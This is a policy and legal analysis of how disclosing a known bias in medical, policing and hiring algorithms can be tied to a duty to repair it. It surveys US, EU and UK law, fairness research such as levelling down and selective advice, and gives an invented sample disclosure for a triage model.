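Roller and colleagues want a warning to lead to improvement, but they accept that equal performance for every group may often be unattainable. On a strict version of their view, a warning alone is acceptable only while a repair is impossible or under way. Someone who cares only about total benefit would drop that condition and keep the model as long as patients overall do better with it than without it.

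The two views conflict only when the money for a repair would do more good elsewhere. If the repair would do more good than any other use of the money, someone who wants the greatest total benefit should demand it too.

Suppose a developer has $1 million to spend. Repairing the model would find ten more cases a year in group B. A new feature would find fifteen more, nearly all of them in group A, which is four times as large. The new feature has the greater total benefit. But group A will still be larger next year, when another new feature may again look like the better investment, so group B could wait indefinitely for its repair even if no one ever decides to refuse it.

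Even if the model makes nobody worse off, as with the safeguard that catches missed moles, the people in group B can complain that the hospital and the developer gave most of the benefit to others when they could have shared it more evenly. Scanlon argues that people can reasonably reject an institution that makes them choose under very bad conditions if others could improve those conditions without great sacrifice. The same reasoning should apply to patients who get no choice. So their complaint is strong when the repair is cheap and weaker when it would use up money that could save many other people.

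This condition makes the strict view more plausible than a simple comparison of totals, but it is easy to abuse. A developer can describe a repair as under way for years, and British police kept using their face-recognition software while its replacement was late. A hospital that took the condition seriously would have to stop using the model once work on the repair stopped, and if the model was helping both groups, both would be worse off.

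### Repairs that help nobody

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1991) set out the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then making better-off people worse off is in one way an improvement even when nobody gains, which is hard to believe.

Developers can level down without meaning to, as Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) explain in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They imagine a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in White patients. A developer could take the Black patients whom the model rates as low-risk with the least confidence and reclassify them as high-risk. Doctors would then catch more cancers among Black patients but also order more unnecessary scans. Once further changes would cause too many false alarms, the developer could still close any remaining gap by reclassifying some White patients from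 high-risk to low-risk. That would leave more cancers undetected in White patients without helping any Black patients.

Standard fairness methods tend to lower performance for the better-served group while raising it for the other, because they look for the most accurate model that also meets a target for equality. Changing a model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Developers often report only the size of the remaining gap, so readers can't tell who gained and who lost.

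The objection is a good reason to reject repairs like the reclassification of White patients, but it doesn't apply to repairs that help somebody. Predicting illness instead of health-care costs must have pushed some White patients out of the highest-risk group, but the extra care would have gone to sicker people. British police lost leads when they raised their threshold, but other people became less likely to be made suspects by mistake.

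Philosophers still disagree about how much the levelling down objection damages egalitarianism. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist it. Some others think moderate egalitarians, who value more than equality, can answer it by judging levelling down to be worse all things considered. Parfit (2012) replies that we should still reject a theory that is wrong about what can make an outcome better. A hospital needn't settle this, because moderate egalitarians and their critics agree that it shouldn't miss cancers just to equalize two numbers.

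Levelling down might be justified as a temporary way to force a repair. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, facing a lawsuit to block it from marrying same-sex couples, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the dispute over the state's marriage law was resolved. Gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. A developer could similarly hold back a model's performance for the majority, so that nobody would want to buy it until it worked acceptably for everyone. But most couples could marry later, while a patient whose cancer goes undetected may not get another chance. The tactic is therefore easier to defend before a model's release than after patients have come to depend on it.

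Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to set a minimum level of performance for every group. The developer may make the model worse for one group only if that is necessary to make it better for another. They tested this on US census data, with a model that selected women much less often than men. Requiring a minimum selection rate raised the women's rate to the men's without lowering the men's. The method usually reduces overall accuracy more than standard ones do for the same degree of equality. Someone also has to choose the minimum, which they regard as a moral decision that shouldn't be made for mathematical convenience. A minimum also allows models that perform better for traditionally disadvantaged groups, which *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* defends.

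Agreeing on a minimum would also make it clearer when a warning is enough. Suppose a hospital decides that a cancer model must detect at least 80 percent of cases in every group. If it detects 75 percent in group B, a warning isn't enough, and the developer owes those patients a fix or another way of finding their cancers. If it detects 82 percent in group B and 90 percent in group A, the developer could reasonably disclose the gap and argue about whether closing it is worthwhile.

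## What does the law require once a bias is known?

Few laws specify what a developer must do about a subgroup disparity. But courts and regulators have long had to decide whether a manufacturer that knows of a danger may warn people about it instead of removing it. Safety law ranks warnings last. A saw maker, for example, should first look for a blade that stops when it touches skin, then fit a guard, and use a warning label only for the danger that remains.

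### Design before warnings

The best-known US statement of this ranking is in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes Restatements to summarise the law, and state courts often follow them. Under section 2, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without that alternative.

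Comment l, a note to that section, covers manufacturers that warn of a risk instead of designing it out. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article about product warnings, quotes it: "Warnings are not, however, a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design." A manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. If it can't, a good warning will normally be enough.

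The practical reason given in the comment is that a warning may not reach the people who use the product, and those who see it may be inattentive or have little motive to follow it. A safer design works even if users don't read or follow a warning. Some British investigators didn't know that a face match was only a lead, and the mock jurors who read Wisconsin's warnings made the same bail decisions as before.

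FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a man who mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim after seeing a prominent warning against it, which pictured someone thrown into the air by an exploding tyre. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld an award in his favor.

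Not every state would have agreed. Under the previous Restatement, from 1965, sellers could assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product wasn't defective if it was safe for those who did. *Remove Child Before Washing* points out that the two versions conflict, and many states built their law on the older one.

It is also unclear how far the ranking applies to biased models. Courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product, and an injured person usually has to show that a safer design was available. A patient could have shown this for the health-care algorithm, because its maker could have predicted illness instead of cost, but it would have been much harder to show for Amsterdam's welfare model.

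The Restatement also has a more lenient rule for prescription drugs and medical devices. Under section 6, their design is defective only if reasonable doctors who knew the risks and benefits wouldn't prescribe them to any class of patients. The manufacturer can usually warn the doctor instead of the patient. A diagnostic model that worked well for White patients and badly for Black patients could pass this test if its maker told doctors about the difference. Courts have been reluctant to adopt the rule, but where it applies, a disclosed bias can be lawful even if the developer could have fixed it.

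European law is stricter about medical devices. Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks "in the following order of priority": safe design and manufacture, then protective measures such as alarms, then safety information and training. The maker of a skin-cancer model that misses melanomas on dark skin would first have to try to improve the model. If that wasn't enough, it could make the software withhold a reassuring result and refer the patient to a dermatologist, before turning to a warning in the instructions.

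A manufacturer doesn't have to reduce a risk so far that the device does less good overall. It may therefore sell a device with a known disparity if any further repair would do patients more harm than good, and if the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The regulation also ranks only ways of dealing with risks, so a model that was safe for everyone but more helpful to some groups might comply without any repair.

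### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies the same three steps to high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for hiring, policing, courts and medicine. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's current text, requires a provider (the Act's term for a developer) to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The provider must then add controls for risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

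The Act implies that the first step takes priority, because the second covers only risks that remain after it. The wording is weaker than in an earlier draft, which would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. The final version requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify how large a disparity could be acceptable. Providers must also test their systems against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, but the Act doesn't specify which error rates to compare between groups.

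The European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. Providers must take appropriate measures to "detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. They must also consider what the data are supposed to measure, which should lead a developer to ask whether spending is a good stand-in for illness.

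Publishing a bias wouldn't satisfy this duty, because a provider has to mitigate it, though not necessarily eliminate it. Article 10 concerns data, so it helps less when the data are sound but a blood test or an X-ray is less informative for some patients.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's text, requires instructions for use that describe known circumstances in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must also report the system's performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate", so it is debatable when they can omit this. The instructions go to the deployer, so a patient or job applicant may never see them.

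Together, the three articles make disclosure the last step. A provider that could feasibly have fixed a harmful bias would break Article 9 even if its instructions described the bias perfectly. A harmful bias would be lawful under the Act if the provider had reduced it as far as technically feasible and could defend its judgment that what remained was acceptable.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that came into force in July 2026, calls bias detection and correction a "substantial public interest". The new Article 4a lets providers use data on race or health when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This makes it harder for developers to argue, as they sometimes do, that they can't check for a disparity because privacy law prevents them from collecting such data. Providers must delete the data once they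 have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. A hospital that deploys someone else's model may use sensitive data in the same way, but Article 4a doesn't require it to look for bias.

The main duties don't apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and policing. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

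Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a biased hiring tool from 2027 indefinitely without breaking the AI Act. If the vendor redesigned the tool to remove the bias, the change might be significant enough to end the exemption and bring in all the Act's other requirements. The exemption could discourage the kind of repair that Article 10 is meant to produce. (Ordinary discrimination law would still apply to the tool.)

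### Two rules for American hospitals

US health care has had one rule that demands action and another that demands information.

| | Anti-discrimination rule (45 CFR 92.210) | Transparency rule for certified software |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Hospitals and other health programs with federal funding | Developers of certified health-record software |
| What they must do | Make reasonable efforts to identify and mitigate discrimination | Give users 31 pieces of information about a predictive tool |
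| Is there a minimum standard for each group? | No | No |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force, but about to end |

The anti-discrimination rule covers any tool that supports clinical decisions. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, that includes both software and paper triage flowcharts. Hospitals must look for tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, then try to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025, according to the American College of Radiology.

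The duty to look has a gap because a model can treat Black patients worse without using race as an input, as the cost-predicting algorithm did. A hospital that searched only for tools with race among their inputs would miss such a model, even though a general ban on discrimination still covers it.

When the federal health department, HHS, issued the rule in 2024, it said that what counts as a reasonable effort would depend partly on a hospital's size and on whether the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination. A disclosure therefore requires more of the hospital. But a hospital that made a serious attempt to reduce the disparity and failed would have complied, so the disparity could lawfully remain. The hospital might also argue that warning its doctors was a reasonable effort. That argument would be weak if the hospital could have bought a better model or withheld the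 output where it was unreliable.

The transparency rule was part of a certification program run by ONC, the HHS office for health information technology. The program is voluntary, but more than 96 percent of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, users have been able to look up details such as who paid for a tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, its training data and its performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also had to apply risk management to their tools, but they could report a severe disparity and still be certified.

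ONC decided in October 2026 to abandon these requirements. It scaled back much of its original plan to deregulate health software, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, but went ahead with eliminating what it calls AI "model cards". The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December, except for some changes that take effect on 1 January 2027.

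ONC's reason, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, was that nobody had demonstrated the cards' clinical utility. The experiments on warnings give that argument some support. But hospitals could also use the cards to choose between products or to work out what they had to mitigate, and neither use depends on doctors remembering a card's contents while treating patients.

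From the end of December, hospitals will still have to make reasonable efforts to mitigate discrimination, but this program will no longer require developers to give them the information they need to do it. A large hospital group can put disclosure into its contracts or test a model on its own patients, but a small rural hospital will find either difficult.

The duty to mitigate has so far survived a court case. In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court struck down parts of the regulation containing the duty, but only to the extent that they covered gender identity. HHS (2026) said in June that the core protections remained in effect. It is unclear how vigorously the department will enforce them. Shortly before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology reported that changing priorities and a reorganisation had made the department's intentions less clear.

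### When a less discriminatory alternative exists

US law distinguishes between treating people worse because of their race or sex and using a neutral practice that affects one group more harshly, which is called disparate impact. Disparate impact law comes closest to giving an organization a reason to fix a disparity once it knows about it.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act sets the rules for employment. Suppose a hiring tool selects White applicants more often than Black applicants. Rejected applicants can bring a case by showing that the tool caused this difference. The employer can defend the tool by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, perhaps because high scorers turn out to be better workers. The applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt another tool that would serve it as well with a smaller disparity.

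An employer that knows about a disparity takes a legal risk if it doesn't look for alternatives. Developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but differ in their disparities, so an alternative may be easier to find than for a written exam. A bias audit under New York's Local Law 144 could help applicants with the first stage of a case, but it wouldn't show whether a better tool existed. If the tool is necessary and nobody can identify a less discriminatory one that works as well, the employer may lawfully keep it.

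Title VII also bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs according to race or sex, so they can't fix a biased model by lowering the threshold for the group that does worse. They have to change something else, such as the model's inputs, its training data or what it predicts.

Since 2025, the federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to eliminate this kind of liability as far as possible. Several departments then changed their regulations under Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs and so covers most hospitals and many police forces. The Department of Justice (2025) changed its rules in December 2025. The Labor Department's change took effect on 2 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's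 *Title VI Shift* (2026), and HHS announced its own on 23 July.

The departments argue that Congress banned only intentional discrimination in Title VI. The Commerce Department's version, in the Federal Register (2026), relies on *Alexander v. Sandoval*, a Supreme Court case from 2001. The court also held in that case that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to the agencies. With the agencies withdrawing as well, people with such claims are "effectively without recourse under Title VI", according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. (LeadingAge represents nonprofit organisations that care for older people.)

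HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. But in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy because it harms a group, not merely knowing that it will. A hospital that openly kept a biased model because it helped most patients, despite knowing that it harmed some groups, would probably be acting lawfully under Title VI as HHS now applies it.

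The anti-discrimination rule for clinical tools still requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts. But the law behind it takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so HHS might now interpret the duty more narrowly for race.

HHS argues that its old regulations pressured hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". This is a reasonable objection to some fixes, such as separate thresholds for Black and White patients, but a weak one to others, such as changing the health-care algorithm's target, which didn't involve giving the model anyone's race.

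These changes don't repeal Title VII, so a rejected job applicant can still sue an employer over disparate impact. LeadingAge notes that the Fair Housing Act still recognises such claims. But applicants seldom know how a tool treated other applicants, and federal investigators could demand records that a private person might need years of litigation to obtain.

### Colorado replaces its AI law

Colorado came closer than any other US state to requiring companies to deal with algorithmic bias in general. Its 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination. A deployer that discovered discrimination would have had to report it to the state's attorney general within 90 days.

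The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May. The new law, due to start on 1 January 2027, drops the duty of reasonable care. Companies will mainly have to tell people when an automated tool contributes to an important decision about them, explain an unfavorable result, and let them correct their data and ask for a human review.

These rights will help someone whose file contains a mistake. They will do less for someone with correct data whom the model misjudges because it works badly for people like them, since that person has nothing to correct. A human reviewer might notice the model's error or might follow its score. The new law doesn't require a company to fix a bias it has disclosed, although the state's ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies.

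### Britain's duty to find out

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires British public authorities, but generally not private companies, to have "due regard" in everything they do to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. This public sector equality duty governs how an authority makes a decision and doesn't require a particular outcome.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, used the public sector equality duty to challenge South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, which compared faces in crowds with a watchlist. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached the duty by never trying to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Bridges didn't have to prove that the software was biased. The court also found that the force had broken privacy and data protection law.

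The force had argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court held that this didn't meet the duty, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal its training data. The court found that understandable, but said the force still had to satisfy itself about bias and could not delegate that responsibility.

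*Bridges* makes ignorance a poor defence for a British public authority. In New York, by contrast, an employer may be safer if it never tests its hiring tool. But *Bridges* gives much less guidance on what an authority must do after it finds a bias. An authority that tested its software, considered the results seriously and recorded its reasons could satisfy the equality duty without fixing the bias. Similarly, the Wisconsin court in *State v. Loomis* allowed judges to keep using a disputed score with a written warning.

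Police chiefs could make that argument about their face-search software, because they had test results and forces updated their equality assessments. It is less clear whether they gave the bias enough weight when they reversed the higher threshold in 2024, because the court had warned about relying on human checks four years earlier.

The Equality Act also bans indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. If a policy puts people of one race or sex at a particular disadvantage, the authority has to show that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Catching rapists and murderers is plainly a legitimate aim. To show that the lower threshold was proportionate, police would need to explain why a stricter setting or a different algorithm couldn't catch enough of them. A court would probably want to see the unpublished figure for how many of the extra matches led to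 the right person.

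## How can disclosure be tied to repair?

Britain's equality duty does not specify what a police force must do once it has found a bias. A legislature, regulator or hospital can decide on the response in advance by writing a rule that sets a definite consequence for a missed deadline or a disparity of a certain size.

### Making the operator justify the gap

New York's audit law doesn't make employers explain a poor impact ratio. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, would put the burden of explanation on the operator. They treat anyone who builds or uses a decision-making algorithm as an agent of the public, in the economist's sense of someone who acts for others but has interests of their own. For example, a lender pays the full cost of better data about a minority group but gets only part of the benefit when more of that group's creditworthy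 applicants receive loans. The applicants may also have too little influence to hold the lender accountable for its mistakes. A gap in error rates therefore suggests that the lender has invested too little.

A gap doesn't prove this, because data may be scarce and the remedy expensive. Cofone and Strandburg therefore propose a rebuttable presumption, under which the operator has to justify the gap or face further demands. The presumption would cover differences in the total error rate and in the balance between false positives and false negatives, as with COMPAS. Operators would begin by publishing error rates, the sources of their data and the outcome they predict. If these looked bad and the operator had no good explanation, it would have to reveal more, but only a regulator or auditor would see sensitive material such as code.

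Under the proposal, an operator that fails to justify a gap must disclose more but need not repair it, so a regulator would have to add a duty to repair. The errors counted must also concern something that matters. The health-care algorithm would have passed if a regulator had counted only errors in predicting cost.

Cofone and Strandburg don't say how large a gap must be to require repair. A fixed threshold is easy to enforce but works badly for small groups. Suppose a model detects 80 percent of cases in every group, but the test includes only 40 sick people from group B. By chance alone, the measured rate for group B will be at least five points too low in about 27 percent of tests. A regulator could instead wait for a statistically significant gap, but with 40 people that rule would miss a real gap of ten points about 70 percent of the time. Two triggers seem better. A large but uncertain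 gap would oblige the operator to collect more data, and a confirmed gap would oblige it to start a repair.

Yap and Lim (2022), in *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting*, apply the "comply or explain" approach from company law to fairness reporting. Under this approach, a company either follows a rule or says publicly why it hasn't. Yap and Lim would have companies disclose which measure of fairness they chose, what they traded away for it and how they tried to reduce bias. Companies would also release their training data or publish an independent audit of it.

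One of Yap and Lim's examples is Robert Williams, a Black man whom Michigan police wrongly arrested for shoplifting after face-recognition software from DataWorks Plus falsely matched him. The company's general manager said it had not formally measured accuracy or bias when it built other firms' algorithms into its product. Under their framework, the company would have had to report error rates by group or explain why it had none, and Detroit's civilian oversight board could have read its response before the police used the software.

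The same approach could cover repair, requiring a developer to close a gap by a certain date or explain what it had tried and why that failed. A regulator or independent reviewer would need to be able to reject bad explanations, because patients can't opt out of a hospital's sepsis alert the way shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike a company's excuse. Yap and Lim hope that fairness reporting will spread as climate reporting has in Britain, where many large companies must now report on climate. That is a reason to think such a rule could become law, but it isn't evidence that companies would repair more.

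### When nobody knows how a model will be used

A company that supplies a general speech-recognition model may not know whether a customer uses it to caption videos or to transcribe trials. Such models make more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. These mistakes are a nuisance in a caption but could affect a judgment if they appear in a court record.

Raman, Shen and colleagues argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that it makes little sense to impose a fixed requirement on a model's outputs, such as the four-fifths rule, before anyone knows what the model will be used for. They would require the model's provider to disclose where the model came from and whom the provider supplies. The deployer, which is closer to the users, would share information about them and run its own tests. Those tests would cover the model's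 outputs, the decisions people make with them, and the model's wider effect on inequality.

Raman and colleagues concede that information may not prevent harm if nobody can demand a remedy. Their proposal addresses a problem that arises earlier, when neither company knows enough to notice a disparity. A duty to repair could then fall on the court, which knows what the transcripts are for. But the court, like New York employers that lease hiring tools, probably can't retrain the model, so it would need a contract that obliges the provider to help. The provider could also use its customer list to alert every other court with the same model, as a carmaker does in a recall.

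### Rules that end a model's use

British police kept searching with biased software for more than two years while they waited for a replacement. A stop rule prevents this by making continued use depend on meeting a condition. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how US federal agencies are run, has issued two such rules for them.

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies using AI that affects rights had to find out whether its performance differed significantly between demographic groups in real use, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*. They then had to mitigate disparities that perpetuated discrimination, and stop using the AI for decisions if they couldn't. An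 agency that wasn't ready by 1 December 2024 could ask for a one-year extension or a waiver, according to Mintz (2024).

The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, were struck by how much survived, including the stop rule, although the new version gives bias and equity a lower priority. (Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum.)

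| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Must agencies compare performance between groups? | Yes, if the AI affects people's rights | No separate requirement |
| What ends use? | Missing practices, or discrimination the agency can't mitigate | Missing practices |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Main exceptions | Waivers and extensions | Waivers and small pilots |

Under the 2025 version, an agency without the minimum practices "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". These practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and a chance to appeal. The assessment must describe how the agency plans to mitigate harms such as unlawful discrimination, and the agency must act on problems it finds later. But no particular disparity requires it to stop using the tool. An agency could find that a tool worked worse for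 Black applicants, write down a plan, have an official sign to accept the risk, and carry on. Other civil rights law would still apply, but the rule on discontinuing use now mostly enforces procedure.

Parts of OMB's procedure would have helped in Britain. It requires a reviewer who took no part in developing the tool, and a signature that makes one official answerable for the risk. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement only by finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The officer must renew each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

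The 2024 rule had little time to work, because OMB replaced it four months after the deadline. Under the 2025 rule, outsiders can use the published waivers to count how often agencies exempt themselves, but not to tell whether the agencies that comply have reduced any disparities.

### Building the warning into the tool

In most of the experiments on bail and loans, reading a warning did little to change people's decisions. Software can act on the warning instead, by withholding output where the model is unreliable or by giving advice only where it is likely to help.

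*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested selective advice with 1,096 online workers. Each worker saw descriptions of 50 real defendants and estimated how likely each was to break the terms of their pretrial release. One group never saw an algorithm's estimate, and another saw it every time after making their own. For a third group, a second program compared the person's estimate with the algorithm's and showed the algorithm's only if it was probably closer to the truth. This program had learned from 6,250 estimates in an earlier experiment. It gave advice in 37 percent of cases and was right about whether to do so 74 percent of the time.

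| | No advice | Advice every time | Advice when likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1 is perfect) | 0.560 | 0.578 | 0.622 |
| False positive rate | 52.6% | 38.0% | 22.9% |
| False negative rate | 36.3% | 41.8% | 51.4% |
| Racial disparity in errors | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.145 |

Selective advice made people clearly more accurate than constant advice did. They wrongly rated far fewer people as high-risk but missed more of those who went on to break the terms, and a judge worried about violent crime might not want that exchange. (The error rates count anyone with an estimate above 30 percent as high-risk.)

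The last row combines how much more often participants wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk with how much more often they wrongly rated White defendants as low-risk. Selective advice barely reduced this disparity compared with constant advice, and the disparity was smallest among participants who received no advice. This isn't surprising, since the program had learned to make estimates more accurate, not to make errors more equal. Selective advice is a promising way to stop people from following bad advice, but this version did little to help Black defendants.

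People also followed advice more closely when they saw it less often. They moved about 81 percent of the way towards the advice when it was selective and 32 percent when it was constant. A group that received advice at random times moved 77 percent of the way, so rarity seems to explain much of the effect. A program that occasionally shows biased advice could do more harm per mistake than one that shows it constantly.

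Deferral has a different drawback, which affects the people whose cases the model leaves to someone else. Suppose patients in an emergency department wait 5 minutes if a model can sort them and 40 minutes if they need a nurse. If the model defers 10 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, the average wait is 8.5 minutes for group A and 19 for group B. The hospital may also have cut its nursing staff because the model handles most patients, which would lengthen the wait for a nurse and affect group B more often. The nurse may also be less accurate than the model is for group A.

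The usual statistics can hide this. If the hospital reports accuracy only for patients the model sorted, it might truthfully publish 90 percent for both groups, even though the model gave no answer for four in ten people in group B. A hospital that uses deferral should publish, for each group, how often the model defers and how long the deferred patients wait. It should also pay for enough staff to see them promptly.

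### A sample disclosure

A bare disclaimer for a triage model might read, "This tool may be less accurate for some patients. Please use clinical judgment." A nurse can't tell from this which patients might be affected, which mistakes to expect or what to do about them.

The invented disclosure below describes a model that marks emergency patients as "urgent" or "can wait". The hospital counts a patient as urgent if their final diagnosis shows they needed immediate care.

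| | What the hospital publishes |
|---|---|
| The gap | From July to September 2026, the model recognised 1,080 of 1,200 urgent patients who did not need an interpreter (90%) and 117 of 150 who did (78%). The gap is 12 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 19. Nurses without the model recognise about 84% and 80%. |
| Likely cause | Nurses write shorter notes about patients who need an interpreter. When staff added details from the interpreters' records, the model recognised 132 of the same 150 patients (88%). |
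| Interim rule | A nurse assesses each patient who needs an interpreter within 15 minutes, without seeing the model's result. The software then alerts the nurse only if the model says "urgent" and the nurse did not. |
| Person responsible | Dr Helen Marsh, medical director, who has the authority to switch the model off. |
| Repair deadline | 31 March 2027. By then, interpreters will join triage by phone and the supplier will have retrained the model on the fuller notes. |
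| Next test | From April to June 2027, an outside auditor will test the model on 150 new urgent patients who need an interpreter. The hospital will publish the results on 15 July, with false alarms and waiting times for both groups. |
| Result that ends use | If the model recognises fewer than 85% of these patients in that test and in a repeat from July to September, the hospital will stop using it on 31 March 2028. |

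Under the interim rule, the software controls what nurses see and when, so they don't have to remember the gap. If the software only hid the "can wait" results, a nurse could infer them from a blank screen. Having the nurse decide first, as Noti and Chen's participants did, avoids that problem. The alerts can then catch patients the nurse has missed without falsely reassuring anyone, though some alerts will be false alarms.

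The stated cause lets a critic judge whether the repair targets the right fault, and the baseline shows why nurses shouldn't simply follow the model for these patients. The outside auditor is there because IBM's own figure for its repaired face-analysis program was much better than the one outsiders measured. On 15 July 2027, anyone can check whether the hospital has done what it promised, whereas the bare disclaimer contains no promise to check.

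Nobody has tested a disclosure like this as a whole. The evidence for deciding before seeing advice comes from studies of laypeople. The deadline will have little effect if no one outside the hospital can enforce it.

### Avoiding tests, gaming measures and stopping too soon

A duty to repair only known disparities would discourage testing, so the duty has to begin with a compulsory test. OMB's stop rule partly does this, since an agency that skips testing has to stop using the AI and so gains nothing by avoiding the test. But the 2025 version doesn't require the test to compare groups. Cofone and Strandburg would make operators calculate error rates for each significant group. They answer the complaint that this is a burden by arguing that developers already collect the data and track their models' performance. That argument is less convincing for a small hospital that bought its model and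 sees few patients from some groups, though several hospitals could pool their results.

Operators also object that people will use published information to cheat. This is sometimes a good reason to keep the details of a model secret, but not its error rates. A loan applicant who learns that a lender wrongly rejects 20 percent of creditworthy women can't use that figure to get a loan she wouldn't repay.

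A more serious problem is that developers can game the chosen measure. Yap and Lim describe attempts to remove gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. The methods greatly reduced the bias on the chosen measure, but other researchers found that the methods had mostly hidden the bias, which could still be recovered from the numbers. Yap and Lim therefore want companies to report their methods alongside their results. The hospital in the example could reach its 85 percent target by marking almost everyone who needs an interpreter as urgent, so the auditor has to report false alarms too. OMB also advises agencies to make sure that vendors haven't trained a model on the data used to test it.

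A stop rule can also remove a useful model by chance. Suppose the hospital's repair works and the model now recognises 88 percent of urgent patients who need an interpreter. In a test of 150 patients, it would have about a 13 percent chance of scoring below 85 percent. Because the hospital requires two failures, the chance of removing the model falls to about 2 percent. If the repair had achieved nothing, the model would have about a 3 percent chance of passing either test. The second test adds three months, during which the interim rule protects the patients.

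Even a justified decision to stop using the model would harm some patients. Without it, nurses would recognise 84 percent of urgent patients who don't need an interpreter, instead of 90 percent, and would miss 72 more of them every three months. The hospital has six months after the second test to find a replacement before its date for ending use, but there may not be a better model to buy. It could then ask for a waiver on the grounds, similar to OMB's, that stopping would increase the overall risk.

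British police could have asked for an extension each year while their new software was late. Publishing their reasons would have made the delay public much sooner, but a hospital or police force can always find reasons to ask for more time. An outside body should therefore decide on any extension, and grant a second one only if the operator shows that it has made progress on the repair since the first.
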